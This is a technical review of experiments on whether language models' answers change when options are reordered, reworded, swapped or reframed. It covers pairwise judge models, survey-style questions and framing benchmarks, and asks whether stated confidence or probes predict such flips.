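Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, found the same thing on a larger scale with nine typed decision models. They compared tasks that have graded options, such as ratings, to tasks whose options are separate categories. Each dataset had 5,000 items, and the models saw each item with its options in the original order and in two random orders. On the graded tasks, the two random orders led to the same answer only 58% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. On the category tasks, they agreed at least 95.6% of the time. Random ordering never changed a model's average accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points on either type of task,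 so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown almost none of these changes in answers.

Gao and colleagues report figures that support the idea that narrow margins matter, although they didn't sort individual flips by confidence either. For the largest Kev model, changing the order moved 5.1 percentage points of probability between options on the category tasks and 9.5 points on the graded ones. The shift less than doubled, but the flip rate rose from 3% to 40%. Neighbouring ratings such as 6 and 7 are close in meaning, and the model's top two options are often close in probability, so a modest shift is enough to swap them. The graded tasks were also much harder, with accuracy of about 25% rather than 88%, so difficulty may account for some of the difference.

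Even with random ordering, the models also had a systematic bias towards some ratings, so their answers were spread over fewer ratings than the correct answers were. The effective number of ratings they used, calculated from entropy, was 35% to 52% too low in the original order and 26% to 46% too low in random orders. On a toxicity scale with 14 equally common levels, Jev put 66% of the items at the lowest level. A model that favours one rating can therefore give the same wrong answer in every order.

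Confidence doesn't reliably expose wrong answers that survive reordering. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every option order. On these questions, all the confidence measures it compared averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, including the stated confidence of models trained to report it.

### From small and typed models to chat models

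The six main experiments differ in what they call confidence and how hard they look for instability.

| Experiment | Models | Confidence compared with instability | Presentations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Three open chat models | Top token's probability, averaged over wordings | 12 wordings |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B | Order-free confidence | 2 orders |
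| Khan and Logesh L | Laya, before and after training | Top probability, averaged over orders | 3 to 6 orders |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B | Probability of the correct options, averaged over prompts | 10 for each feature, plus the original |
| Sharma and colleagues | Jev, Laya and Kev | Not compared | 6 wordings of the priority rule |
| Gao and colleagues | Nine typed decision models | Not compared | 3 orders |

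None of these experiments measures how well the confidence from one ordinary prompt, which is what most users have, separates answers that flip from answers that don't. The closest result is the AUROC of 0.869 that Hu and colleagues got from Qwen3-32B's original margin. It covers only questions the model first answered correctly, so it may not hold for a normal mixture of right and wrong answers.

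The numbers also may not carry over to the most capable chat models, because more capable models are not always more stable. In a side test on programming problems, Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more problems than Llama3-70B, but their sensitivity scores were about twice as high. Llama3-70B looked steadier partly because it tended to fail hard problems under every wording, while GPT-4o solved some of them under certain wordings and failed them under others.

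Another obstacle is that chat models can reason before they answer. A model that does this will often name its answer before it writes the option letter, so the letter's probability is likely to be close to 100% even if another run of reasoning would have reached a different answer. Huang and colleagues avoided this by switching off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and reading the probabilities of the option letters directly. Some providers also return no probabilities for the alternatives, so users of those models have to rely on stated confidence or repeated samples, which may behave differently.

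Asking a model to state its confidence can change its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models would abandon an answer during a persuasive conversation. Answers with lower initial confidence changed more often, but this is only indirect evidence about reordering, rewording and reframing, because persuasion adds new arguments. Asking for a confidence score along with the answer also made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

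Several 2026 tests measure instability in chat models and newer closed models, but don't sort it by confidence. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 4.4% of paraphrases wrong after answering the original question correctly, compared with 26.2% for the much smaller LLaMA-3 8B. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studied how chat models respond to a user's opinions and objections, found mostly small order effects, except in gpt-5-mini. The order of the options shifted that model's answers by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the last option in yes/no questions, but by up to 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its answer freely. A correction for position bias measured in one format could therefore increase the bias in the other.

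Khan and Logesh L also ran the chat model gemma4-31b on 246 of their easier questions, in every rotation, and its answer flipped on three. This suggests that flips are rare on similar questions, but three are far too few to show whether flips happen at low confidence.

Harder questions can produce enough changed answers to compare flip rates at different levels of confidence. Huang and colleagues included GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, among their typed decision models. It gave the same answer whenever they repeated an identical request, but shuffling changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, the flip rate was 27.7%, or nearly 400 of 1,400 questions. However, Huang and colleagues compared flip rates by confidence only for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B.

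## Experiments on models that judge pairs of answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others. In *pairwise judging*, the model reads a question and two responses and decides which response is better. Repeating the judgment once with the responses swapped covers both possible orders. Several experiments with this *swap test* also recorded the judge's confidence, and some included large closed models.

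Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early swap test on three judge models. For each of the 80 opening questions in their MT-Bench benchmark, they generated two answers with GPT-3.5 and asked each judge which was better, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first. Its consistency rose to 56% when they renamed the assistants, so part of this bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was also hard because two answers from the same model are often about equally good, so even a slight preference for one position can decide the verdict.

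A verdict that changes when the two responses swap places may reflect a preference for one position or just random variation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates these explanations with a short calculation. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p, wherever that response appears, the verdict flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, the verdict flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. One judge in that study, a Gemma model, picked the first response in about 88% of its verdicts, which corresponds to a flip rate of 79%.

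A flip rate below 50% could come from position bias or random variation, so researchers also need to check which position the inconsistent verdicts favour, or repeat the comparison in the same order. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts on MT-Bench favoured the answer shown first six times as often as the one shown second, which suggests position bias.

The direction of position bias can also change with the task. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the typed decision model Jev compared pairs in two political science studies. Swapping the order changed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in the other, while repeating 493 identical requests changed only 1.4%. Jev leaned towards the second position in the first study but had almost no average lean in the other, so a position bonus measured on one task may be wrong for the next.

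### Predicting a flip from one verdict

A swap test doubles the number of judgments, so Shaik and colleagues tested whether information from the first judgment alone could predict the test's result. They used four small open models as judges and 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding problems. Swapping the responses changed between 32% and 50% of the verdicts. In a control, repeating the prompts changed none, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes.

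The judges were also less accurate on the pairs where their verdicts flipped. In the original order, they were right on 47% to 51% of those pairs, compared with 60% to 69% of the stable ones. A judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs must average 50% across the two orders.

Their main predictor was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. If h is the list of activations, the probe gives each one a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

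P(flip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Shaik and colleagues recorded h at four depths in the network, just before the model wrote its verdict. They fitted the weights w and the constant c on pairs whose swap results they knew, then tested the probe on pairs from other questions. The probe needs only the first order to make a prediction.

They compared it with two simpler predictors. One used the logit margin (the difference between the scores of the two possible verdicts) and its absolute value. The other, a combined baseline, added the judge's stated confidence, the difference in length between the responses, and which response the judge had chosen.

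| Judge | Flip rate | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, logit margin | AUROC, combined baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The probe did best for every judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the other predictors were barely better than guessing.

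If the position bonus had been the same for every pair, the combined baseline would have predicted every flip, so its weak results are further evidence that the effect of position varies between pairs. The margin may also have been a worse predictor because the judges wrote brief reasoning before their verdict.

The margin predicted flips partly because it indicated which response the judge had picked. When a judge favours one position, its verdicts for the response in that position are the ones at risk of flipping. Shaik and colleagues therefore ran another comparison, between flipping pairs and stable pairs on which the judge had made the same initial choice. For Qwen3-8B, the margin's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59, while the probe's fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The probe must therefore be using information beyond the initial choice.

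The probe also worked on different data. Shaik and colleagues trained one for each judge on all the JudgeBench pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,802 pairs of responses to MT-Bench questions. Flip rates were lower, at 17% to 38%, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85. They report no margin or combined baseline for this test, so it is unclear whether the probe still outperformed them.

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so these results don't show that the judges have any internal estimate of whether their verdict will change. Shaik and colleagues also caution that they tested only small models and asked for confidence before the verdict. Their method requires access to activations, so it can't be used on closed models.

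### Confident flips in larger judges

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on Jev and fourteen chat models, using 1,850 pairs. They took 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench. The chat models stated their confidence by writing a verdict and a probability for each response, with no explanation. Jev returned its probabilities directly. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen response. For two options, a probability of 0.9 equals 80% in Jev's own confidence field, by the formula that Imperatrice and colleagues give.

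The table shows how many flips happened when the judge's first verdict had a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Judge | Flips | Flips at 0.9 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Jev | 95 | 3 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 230 | 28 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 7 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 111 | 18 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 28 | 32% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 140 | 48 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 208 | 80 | 38% |
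| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 40 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 98 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 131 | 70% |

Jev's verdicts flipped 46% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6, and 22%, 10% and 1.5% of the time in the next three confidence bands. Only 3 of its 1,293 verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or above flipped. Predicting flips only from whether confidence was at least 0.9 gives an AUROC of 0.85, well above what the logit margin achieved for the small open judges.

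GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence predicted flips even better. The error rates that Li and colleagues report imply that the model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on about 1,600 of the 1,850 pairs, and that none of those verdicts flipped. The same split gives an AUROC of about 0.94, but this estimate is imprecise because only 23 verdicts flipped.

A judge can have a low share of confident flips because it is rarely confident. One version of the open typed model Laya flipped on more than 70% of pairs but never at a confidence of 0.9 or more. In a related test with 9,000 judgments, it reached 0.9 only once. A filter at that threshold would let through almost none of its judgments, so the absence of confident flips is little evidence that its confidence predicts which judgments will flip.

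A high share can also overstate the problem when a model rarely flips. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only 77 pairs, so most of its verdicts were stable whatever its confidence. But a filter at 0.9 would miss more than half of its flips. For Qwen3.5 27B, which flipped more than twice as often, the same filter would miss 70%.

Jev's confidence also separated the questions where its choice changed from those where it didn't when it judged four responses instead of two. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 questions, rotating the responses so that each appeared once in every position. Jev chose the same response in all four rotations on 87 questions. On the other 13, its confidence in the averaged result was always below 0.56.

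### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Li and colleagues used this pattern to build a confidence filter. Jev judges each pair in both orders, and software averages the two probabilities. If the more probable response has an average of at least 0.9, the filter keeps Jev's verdict. Otherwise, it sends the pair to GPT-6 Astra, which judges the pair without access to Jev's verdict.

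They set the threshold on 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. The system kept Jev's verdict on 68.5% of these and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. The pairs it sent contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time. The combined system could beat GPT-6 Astra because the two models made different mistakes.

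Jev kept 75% of the RewardBench pairs but only 35% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, so a threshold chosen on a mixture of both could be too lenient for the harder pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then tried a stricter procedure on two new sets of difficult problems. For each set, they took 100 pairs that already had benchmark labels and chose the loosest threshold that would lower accuracy by at most two points, even by a pessimistic estimate. The thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 further pairs, the system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to that model and saved only a quarter of the cost.

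These accuracy figures don't measure stability directly, but the swap results suggest that the filter removes most order-dependent verdicts. If Jev had judged each of the 1,850 pairs in only one order, a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 92 of its 95 flipped pairs to GPT-6 Astra, which rarely flips.

The filter works less well against a preference for a writing style. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs from RM-Bench, where the same answers appear in plainer and more elaborate versions. When the better answer was more elaborate, 1.5% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above were wrong. When the worse answer was more elaborate, 7.9% were wrong, even though Jev had judged both orders. Because this bias is systematic, neither swapping the answers nor setting a high threshold reliably exposes it.

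### Confidence that changes with the order

A judge that picks the correct answer in both orders may still be more confident in one order than in the other. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tampered ML* with proposals for machine learning experiments. They took experiments from published papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The median proposal had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the words. Models read both versions, picked one as sounder and then stated their confidence as high, medium or low.

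The 1,858 pairs were hard to judge, partly because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs (47%). A second model checked its reasoning and found that in 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 had correctly explained the flaw when it gave the right answer. In the other order, a judge might call the same flaw standard practice, or even a strength. A convincing explanation is therefore not good evidence that a verdict will stay the same when the answers are swapped.

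Ebadian and colleagues isolated the effect of order on confidence by looking only at pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders. Several models were less confident when the original proposal came second. The effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4. Changes in the other direction occurred in at most 4.4% of pairs for any model they list.

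When these models were right in only one order, it was often the one with the original first, which suggests a preference for the first position. Stated confidence should then drop when the right answer moves to second place if it reflects the content plus the position bonus (d + b in the two-option model), but not if it reflects the content alone (d). Given the drop, stated confidence seems to include some of the position effect, at least in these models.

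Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop in confidence. The models did write longer reasoning when the original came second, but most of them did so even on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item, although it judged 258 of the 1,858 pairs correctly in only one of the two orders. The AUROC of its reported confidence is therefore 0.5.

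### Position compared with other cues

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared order with other irrelevant cues that can change a verdict, using eight typed decision models and seven chat models, five of them from 2026. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each cue changed, after subtracting those that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

| Cue | Eight typed models | Five chat models from 2026 |
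|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two responses | 8 to 24 | 1 to 6 |
| A claim that most people prefer the worse response | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 |
| An invented citation in the worse response | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 |
| An invented citation in the better response | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 |
| An emotional tone in either response | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 |
| A neutral note about one response | 2 to 5 | −1 to 2 |

Newer chat models were much less sensitive to order than GPT-3.5 Turbo (37 per 100) and GPT-4o (21 per 100), but no less sensitive to tone or citations. So a judge that gives the same verdict when the answers are swapped can still change it for other irrelevant reasons.

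For most cues, including order, the typed models' confidence helped predict which verdicts would flip. Across those cues, 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. In a statistical model that accounted for cue type and differences between prompts, each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip.

An emotional tone or a citation in the better response often changed even confident verdicts. The typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better response had an emotional tone. A fearful tone alone changed 73% of its verdicts, because the tone shifted the model's preferences by more than their original wide margins.

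These two tests are harder to interpret than swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and clarity was part of what made one response better. The citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so marking a response down for them may have been justified.

Swaps, citations in the worse response, claimed majorities and emotional tones each also moved the typical typed model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. This fits the prediction that a shift can affect confident answers without flipping them. These changes matter when software uses the probability, for example as a reward for training another model.

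A well-calibrated model could still be easy to sway. Perplexity Decider was one of the two best-calibrated typed models on the set of real user questions, with an average gap of 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Yet a claimed majority changed 26% of its verdicts, one of the highest rates.

### What stated confidence adds

Only the experiment on small open judges compared stated confidence with other signals from the same judgment, and stated confidence added very little. Combining the logit margin with stated confidence, the response lengths and the initial choice changed the AUROC by between −0.01 and +0.03 compared with the margin alone. Shaik and colleagues give no AUROC for stated confidence by itself, so it may still have carried some of the same information as the margin.

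Many closed chat models don't give users the token probabilities needed to calculate a margin, so users can't compare it with the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence can be very useful for these models, as with GPT-6 Astra, or miss most of the flips, as with Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues collected only written probabilities from these models, so we can't tell from their results whether token probabilities would have predicted flips better, or whether the two would work better together.

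How a judge reports its confidence may matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose "high" when it had three words to choose from. When Li and colleagues asked it for probabilities instead, it gave less than 0.9 on 37 of the 77 pairs where it later flipped. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

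## Survey and opinion questions

A survey question about whether a country's military should be larger or smaller has no correct answer. Researchers who put such a question to a language model can't check whether a stable answer is also right, and accuracy doesn't limit how many answers can flip, as it does when questions have correct answers. A survey's result is the share of people who give each answer, so researchers tend to sample many answers from the model and compare the shares under two versions of the question. A move from 55% to 95% "yes" is a large change, even though the most common answer stays the same.

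Survey researchers use the term *response effect* for a change in people's answers caused by the wording, format or order of the questions. A model used in place of survey respondents should arguably show the same effects. One test is whether the model is easier to sway when it is uncertain, as many researchers believe people are.

### Certainty and response effects in people

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, checked whether models fit a finding that people who are more confident in their opinions are less affected by changes to a question. They cite a 1987 chapter by Hippler and Schwarz, and the idea appears to go back to the pair's experiments in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986). That paper examined why more people say something should not be allowed than say it should be forbidden. Hippler and Schwarz attributed the gap to indifferent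 respondents, who want neither to forbid the thing nor to allow it, and supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested the broader claim and found little support for it. In US telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984, they gave two random halves of each sample different versions of a question. They also asked how certain people were, how strongly they felt or how important the issue was to them. Across 27 experiments, they made 31 comparisons between people with stronger and weaker opinions. People with weaker opinions were more affected by the change in the question in 15 comparisons and less affected in 16. The one consistent exception was adding a middle option, such as leaving the penalties for marijuana as they are. In all three experiments that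 tested this, the middle option drew more people with weaker opinions.

Their results on forbidding and allowing contradict the explanation based on indifference. The wording changed answers by 17.0 percentage points among people who were very certain and 18.9 points among people who found the issue difficult. In a repeat that measured strength of feeling, the effect was 21.7 points among people with stronger feelings and almost zero among the rest.

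Whether people who are certain seem harder to sway can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. Krosnick and Schuman asked whether US oil would be used up in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. Putting "used up" last instead of first raised its share from 7.8% to 16.7% among people who were very certain, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among the others. The less certain group moved twice as far in percentage points, but the shifts in log-odds were nearly equal, at 0.86 for the very certain and 0.79 for the others. The same shift in log-odds changes the percentages more in an evenly divided group than in a lopsided one.

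Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, and Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, returned to the question with other measures of how strongly people hold their views. So the human finding was less settled than the comparison with models implies. If a model's uncertainty doesn't predict response effects, that alone doesn't show the model is unlike people.

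### Nine models and five kinds of change

Tjuatja and colleagues took opinion questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center, and changed them in five ways that earlier research had tested on people.

| Change to the question | Pairs of questions | Typical human response |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a choice into a suggestion to agree with | 176 | More people choose the suggested answer |
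| Asking about forbidding instead of allowing | 40 | Fewer people forbid than refuse to allow |
| Reversing the options | 271 | People favour options near the top of a written list |
| Adding "don't know" | 126 | Some people leave the middle option for "don't know" |
| Removing or adding a middle option | 126 | Without a middle option, people choose the milder options on either side |

As a control, they also misspelled the original questions by replacing letters at random, swapping neighbouring letters or scrambling the middle of each word. Earlier research suggested that such errors don't change people's answers.

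They tested nine models: Llama 2 in three sizes, the chat version of each, a fine-tuned relative called Solar, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Each model answered every version of every question 50 times, giving a single letter each time. No model reproduced all five human patterns, and every model's answers changed significantly with at least some of the misspellings. The Llama 2 chat models were generally less sensitive than the base models to the five changes, but more sensitive to misspellings.

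They measured uncertainty with normalized entropy, the entropy of the 50 answers divided by log₂ n for a question with n options, so the maximum is 1 for any number of options. If 40 answers are one option and 10 are another, the normalized entropy is 0.72 on a two-option question and 0.36 on a four-option question. Each answer is one randomly sampled letter, so the share of answers for each option approximates the model's token probability for that option's letter, with the options in one order.

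Tjuatja and colleagues then correlated the uncertainty with the size of the shift. They report no correspondence in seven of the nine models and weak positive correlations in Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, but their detailed results are more mixed. In the table, a positive number means less certain answers shifted more, and a dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

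| Model | Suggestion | Forbid/allow | Reversed options | "Don't know" | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | – | −0.71 | −0.85 | – | −0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | −0.79 | −0.78 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.15 | −0.76 | −0.12 | – | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | – | −0.41 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.19 | −0.39 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
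| Solar | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | – | 0.36 | 0.59 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.31 | – | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The Llama 2 model with consistently positive correlations in the table is the 70B chat version, so the text probably names the wrong one. Across the table, 20 correlations are positive, 10 are negative and 15 are not significant. Uncertainty was often related to the size of the shift, but the direction depended on the model and the type of change, so you could not tell from a model's certainty alone whether its answer was more or less likely to shift.

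### Why confident answers sometimes shifted most

A preference for "yes", or for the letter A, could explain the strong negative correlations on the forbidding questions. In most of the example pairs, "yes" is option A under both wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question with probability p. It then supports forbidding something with probability p, but opposes allowing it with probability 1 − p, although the two should be about equal. The gap between them is 2p − 1. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the gap grows from 0 to 60 to 90 points, while the entropy falls from 1 to 0.72 to 0.29. So the more confident this model is, the more its answers contradict each other.

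The base Llama 2 models fit this pattern. The share of answers in favour of forbidding was 42 to 60 percentage points higher than the share against allowing, the reverse of the human effect. In the two-option model from earlier, this is the case where most of the confidence comes from the bonus b and very little from the content.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found more direct evidence of this in 43 models, using 25 questions from a US census survey on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. People's answers split almost evenly on some questions and overwhelmingly favour one option on others, such as "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But the entropy of each model's answers varied much less from question to question, and the differences between models came largely from how strongly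 they favoured certain letters and positions. The base models' answers were close to an even split on every question when averaged over different orders of the options.

This may also explain the missing correlations, since a model's uncertainty can't predict which answers will shift if it is about the same on every question, but it doesn't fit the base models in the table, which have the strongest correlations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that entropy varied more between questions in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In the table, 16 of the 19 significant correlations for tuned models are positive, compared with 4 of 11 for base models. Uncertainty may therefore predict shifts better after tuning, when less of it reflects a preference for a particular answer letter.

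Chance could also account for some of the positive correlations. With 50 answers per version, chance typically shifts an answer's share by about 10 points between versions if the share is near 50%, but by only about 4 points if it is near 95%. Because the correlations use the size of the shift and ignore its direction, uncertain questions would appear less stable even if the change in wording had no effect. Correlating uncertainty with the differences between two runs of the original question would show how much of the relationship is due to chance.

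Some question pairs also differ in more than presentation. Adding a "don't know" option gives the model an answer it didn't have before, so choosing it can be reasonable. In one example pair meant to contrast "forbid" with "allow", one version asks about advertisers and the other about employers.

These results come from an early generation of models. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried GPT-4 but found it extremely difficult to get valid answers from it. Their finding about seven of the nine models is weak evidence about current models, especially since the 2026 models that judged pairs of answers differed widely in how well their confidence predicted flips.

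### Confident answers that changed with the wording

Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) 1,268 statements covering facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and claims about fiction. Many have a correct answer, but some of the controversies are matters of opinion, such as whether government surveillance is unethical. In one wording, they asked only whether the statement was true. In the others, they asked whether it was true in the real world, appealed to scientific knowledge, or presented the statement as the user's own belief. The model had to answer yes or no, and they recorded its confidence as the probability of the answer it chose.

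Only 27 of the 5,072 answers had a confidence below 60%, on a scale that starts at 50%. The answer under the plain wording differed from the answer under one of the other three wordings in 332 of 3,804 comparisons, or 8.7%, according to the counts for each category. (The text gives a lower rate of 6.2%.) The low-confidence answers could account for at most 35 of these changes. In at least 297 of them, or about nine in ten, both answers had at least 60% confidence.

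A higher threshold might have caught more of them. Misconceptions, fiction and controversies had the most answers below 90% confidence, and answers about misconceptions and fiction were also the most likely to change. However, Khatun and Brown compared confidence and changes only by category. Also, not every change is a failure. Hobbits live in Middle-earth in the novels, so adding "in the real world" should change the answer.

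An answer given with very high confidence could also change with the format. GPT-3 answered "no" to the statement that Earth is the only known planet to support life, with a probability above 99% under all four wordings. When Khatun and Brown had it write a full reply instead, it agreed with the statement under three of the four.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

In a survey, each answer can also depend on the questions before it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied this with yes/no judgments rather than opinion surveys. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They saw each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly mixed. Each model judged each item ten times under each condition. Its most common answer after earlier questions differed from the one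 it gave in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of comparisons.

It is unclear which way the answers moved. Temkit says the models followed the earlier answers and also drifted towards "no". But by the paper's formula, the share of "no" answers fell by 11 points after a history of mostly "no" and by 10 points after an even mixture, while the share of "yes" rose by 5 points after mostly "yes", which would mean all three histories pushed the models towards "yes". The examples also fit this reading, since GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten fresh runs but accepted them in all ten runs after a history of mostly "no".

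The shift was larger when the model was less certain. Temkit measured certainty by how often the ten fresh runs agreed. The average score moved by 4.1 points on items where they all agreed, 9.2 points where they varied a little and 13.5 points where they varied most. These averages are only a rough guide because some shifts cancel out: a move towards "yes" counts as negative after some histories and positive after others. The correlation between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift avoids this problem and is fairly strong, at 0.47. However, ten runs leave a lot of random variation, which would inflate the correlation.

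Items with full agreement across fresh runs still shifted significantly. A person also couldn't easily pick out the items the models were uncertain about. The models gave the same answer in every fresh run for 79% of the items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous.

Most of the effect was already present after five earlier questions. In a smaller test on two models, replacing the earlier judgments with trivia questions made the shift much smaller, so the judgments mattered more than the length of the conversation. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item when mistakes would have serious consequences.

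Earlier questions can also change how certain a model says it is. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They then asked for the probability that this person was the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100% in all 210 conversations where it had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. When it made that estimate afterward, its probabilities varied, with a median of 95%. The order of the questions also affected GPT-4o and, less strongly, people.

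## Framing experiments

Suppose someone with $20,000 in savings asks a language model about investing $8,000 of it in a friend's startup. One version of the question gives the investment a 60% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives it a 40% chance of not leading to one. The odds are the same, so the model should give the same advice. Both prompts come from FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark that *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* introduced in October 2026.

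The benchmark has 240 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal matters. Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, in gain, loss and neutral wordings. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Switching from the gain to the loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32.4%. Only 0.6% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, so a study that counted only full reversals would have found almost no framing effect. The recommendation went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681, so more than nine in ten changes made the advice more cautious.

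### Confidence moves with the frame

The models' stated confidence differed between the two wordings by 0.70 points on average, and it was 0.35 points higher under the loss wording. The rating refers to the recommendation, which had often moved from "uncertain" to "no", so a more pessimistic description can raise confidence. The difference in confidence also depended on the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Confidence under loss minus gain | Average difference in either direction |
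|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.79 | 0.89 |
| 40% | +0.56 | 0.71 |
| 60% | +0.19 | 0.58 |
| 80% | −0.14 | 0.63 |

This pattern would make sense if the loss wording pushes the models towards "no". When success is unlikely, they probably favour "no" already, so the wording would make them more confident. When success is likely, the wording would work against their preferred answer. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect some of the framing effect, as it reflected some of the position effect in several judge models.

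The difference is hard to notice in the written advice. Three annotators who didn't know which wording the model had seen rated 140 pairs of responses and found no significant difference in how certain the responses sounded.

The paper does not test, in its main results or appendices, whether low confidence under one wording predicts a different recommendation under the other. It reports only averages for each model and each probability level. Across the seven models, the share of recommendations that changed is almost uncorrelated with the average change in confidence. GPT-4o-mini changed 63% of its recommendations and Qwen3-VL-235B changed 22%, but their confidence changed by similar amounts (0.62 and 0.71 points). Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 33% of its recommendations, and its confidence changed by 1.57 points.

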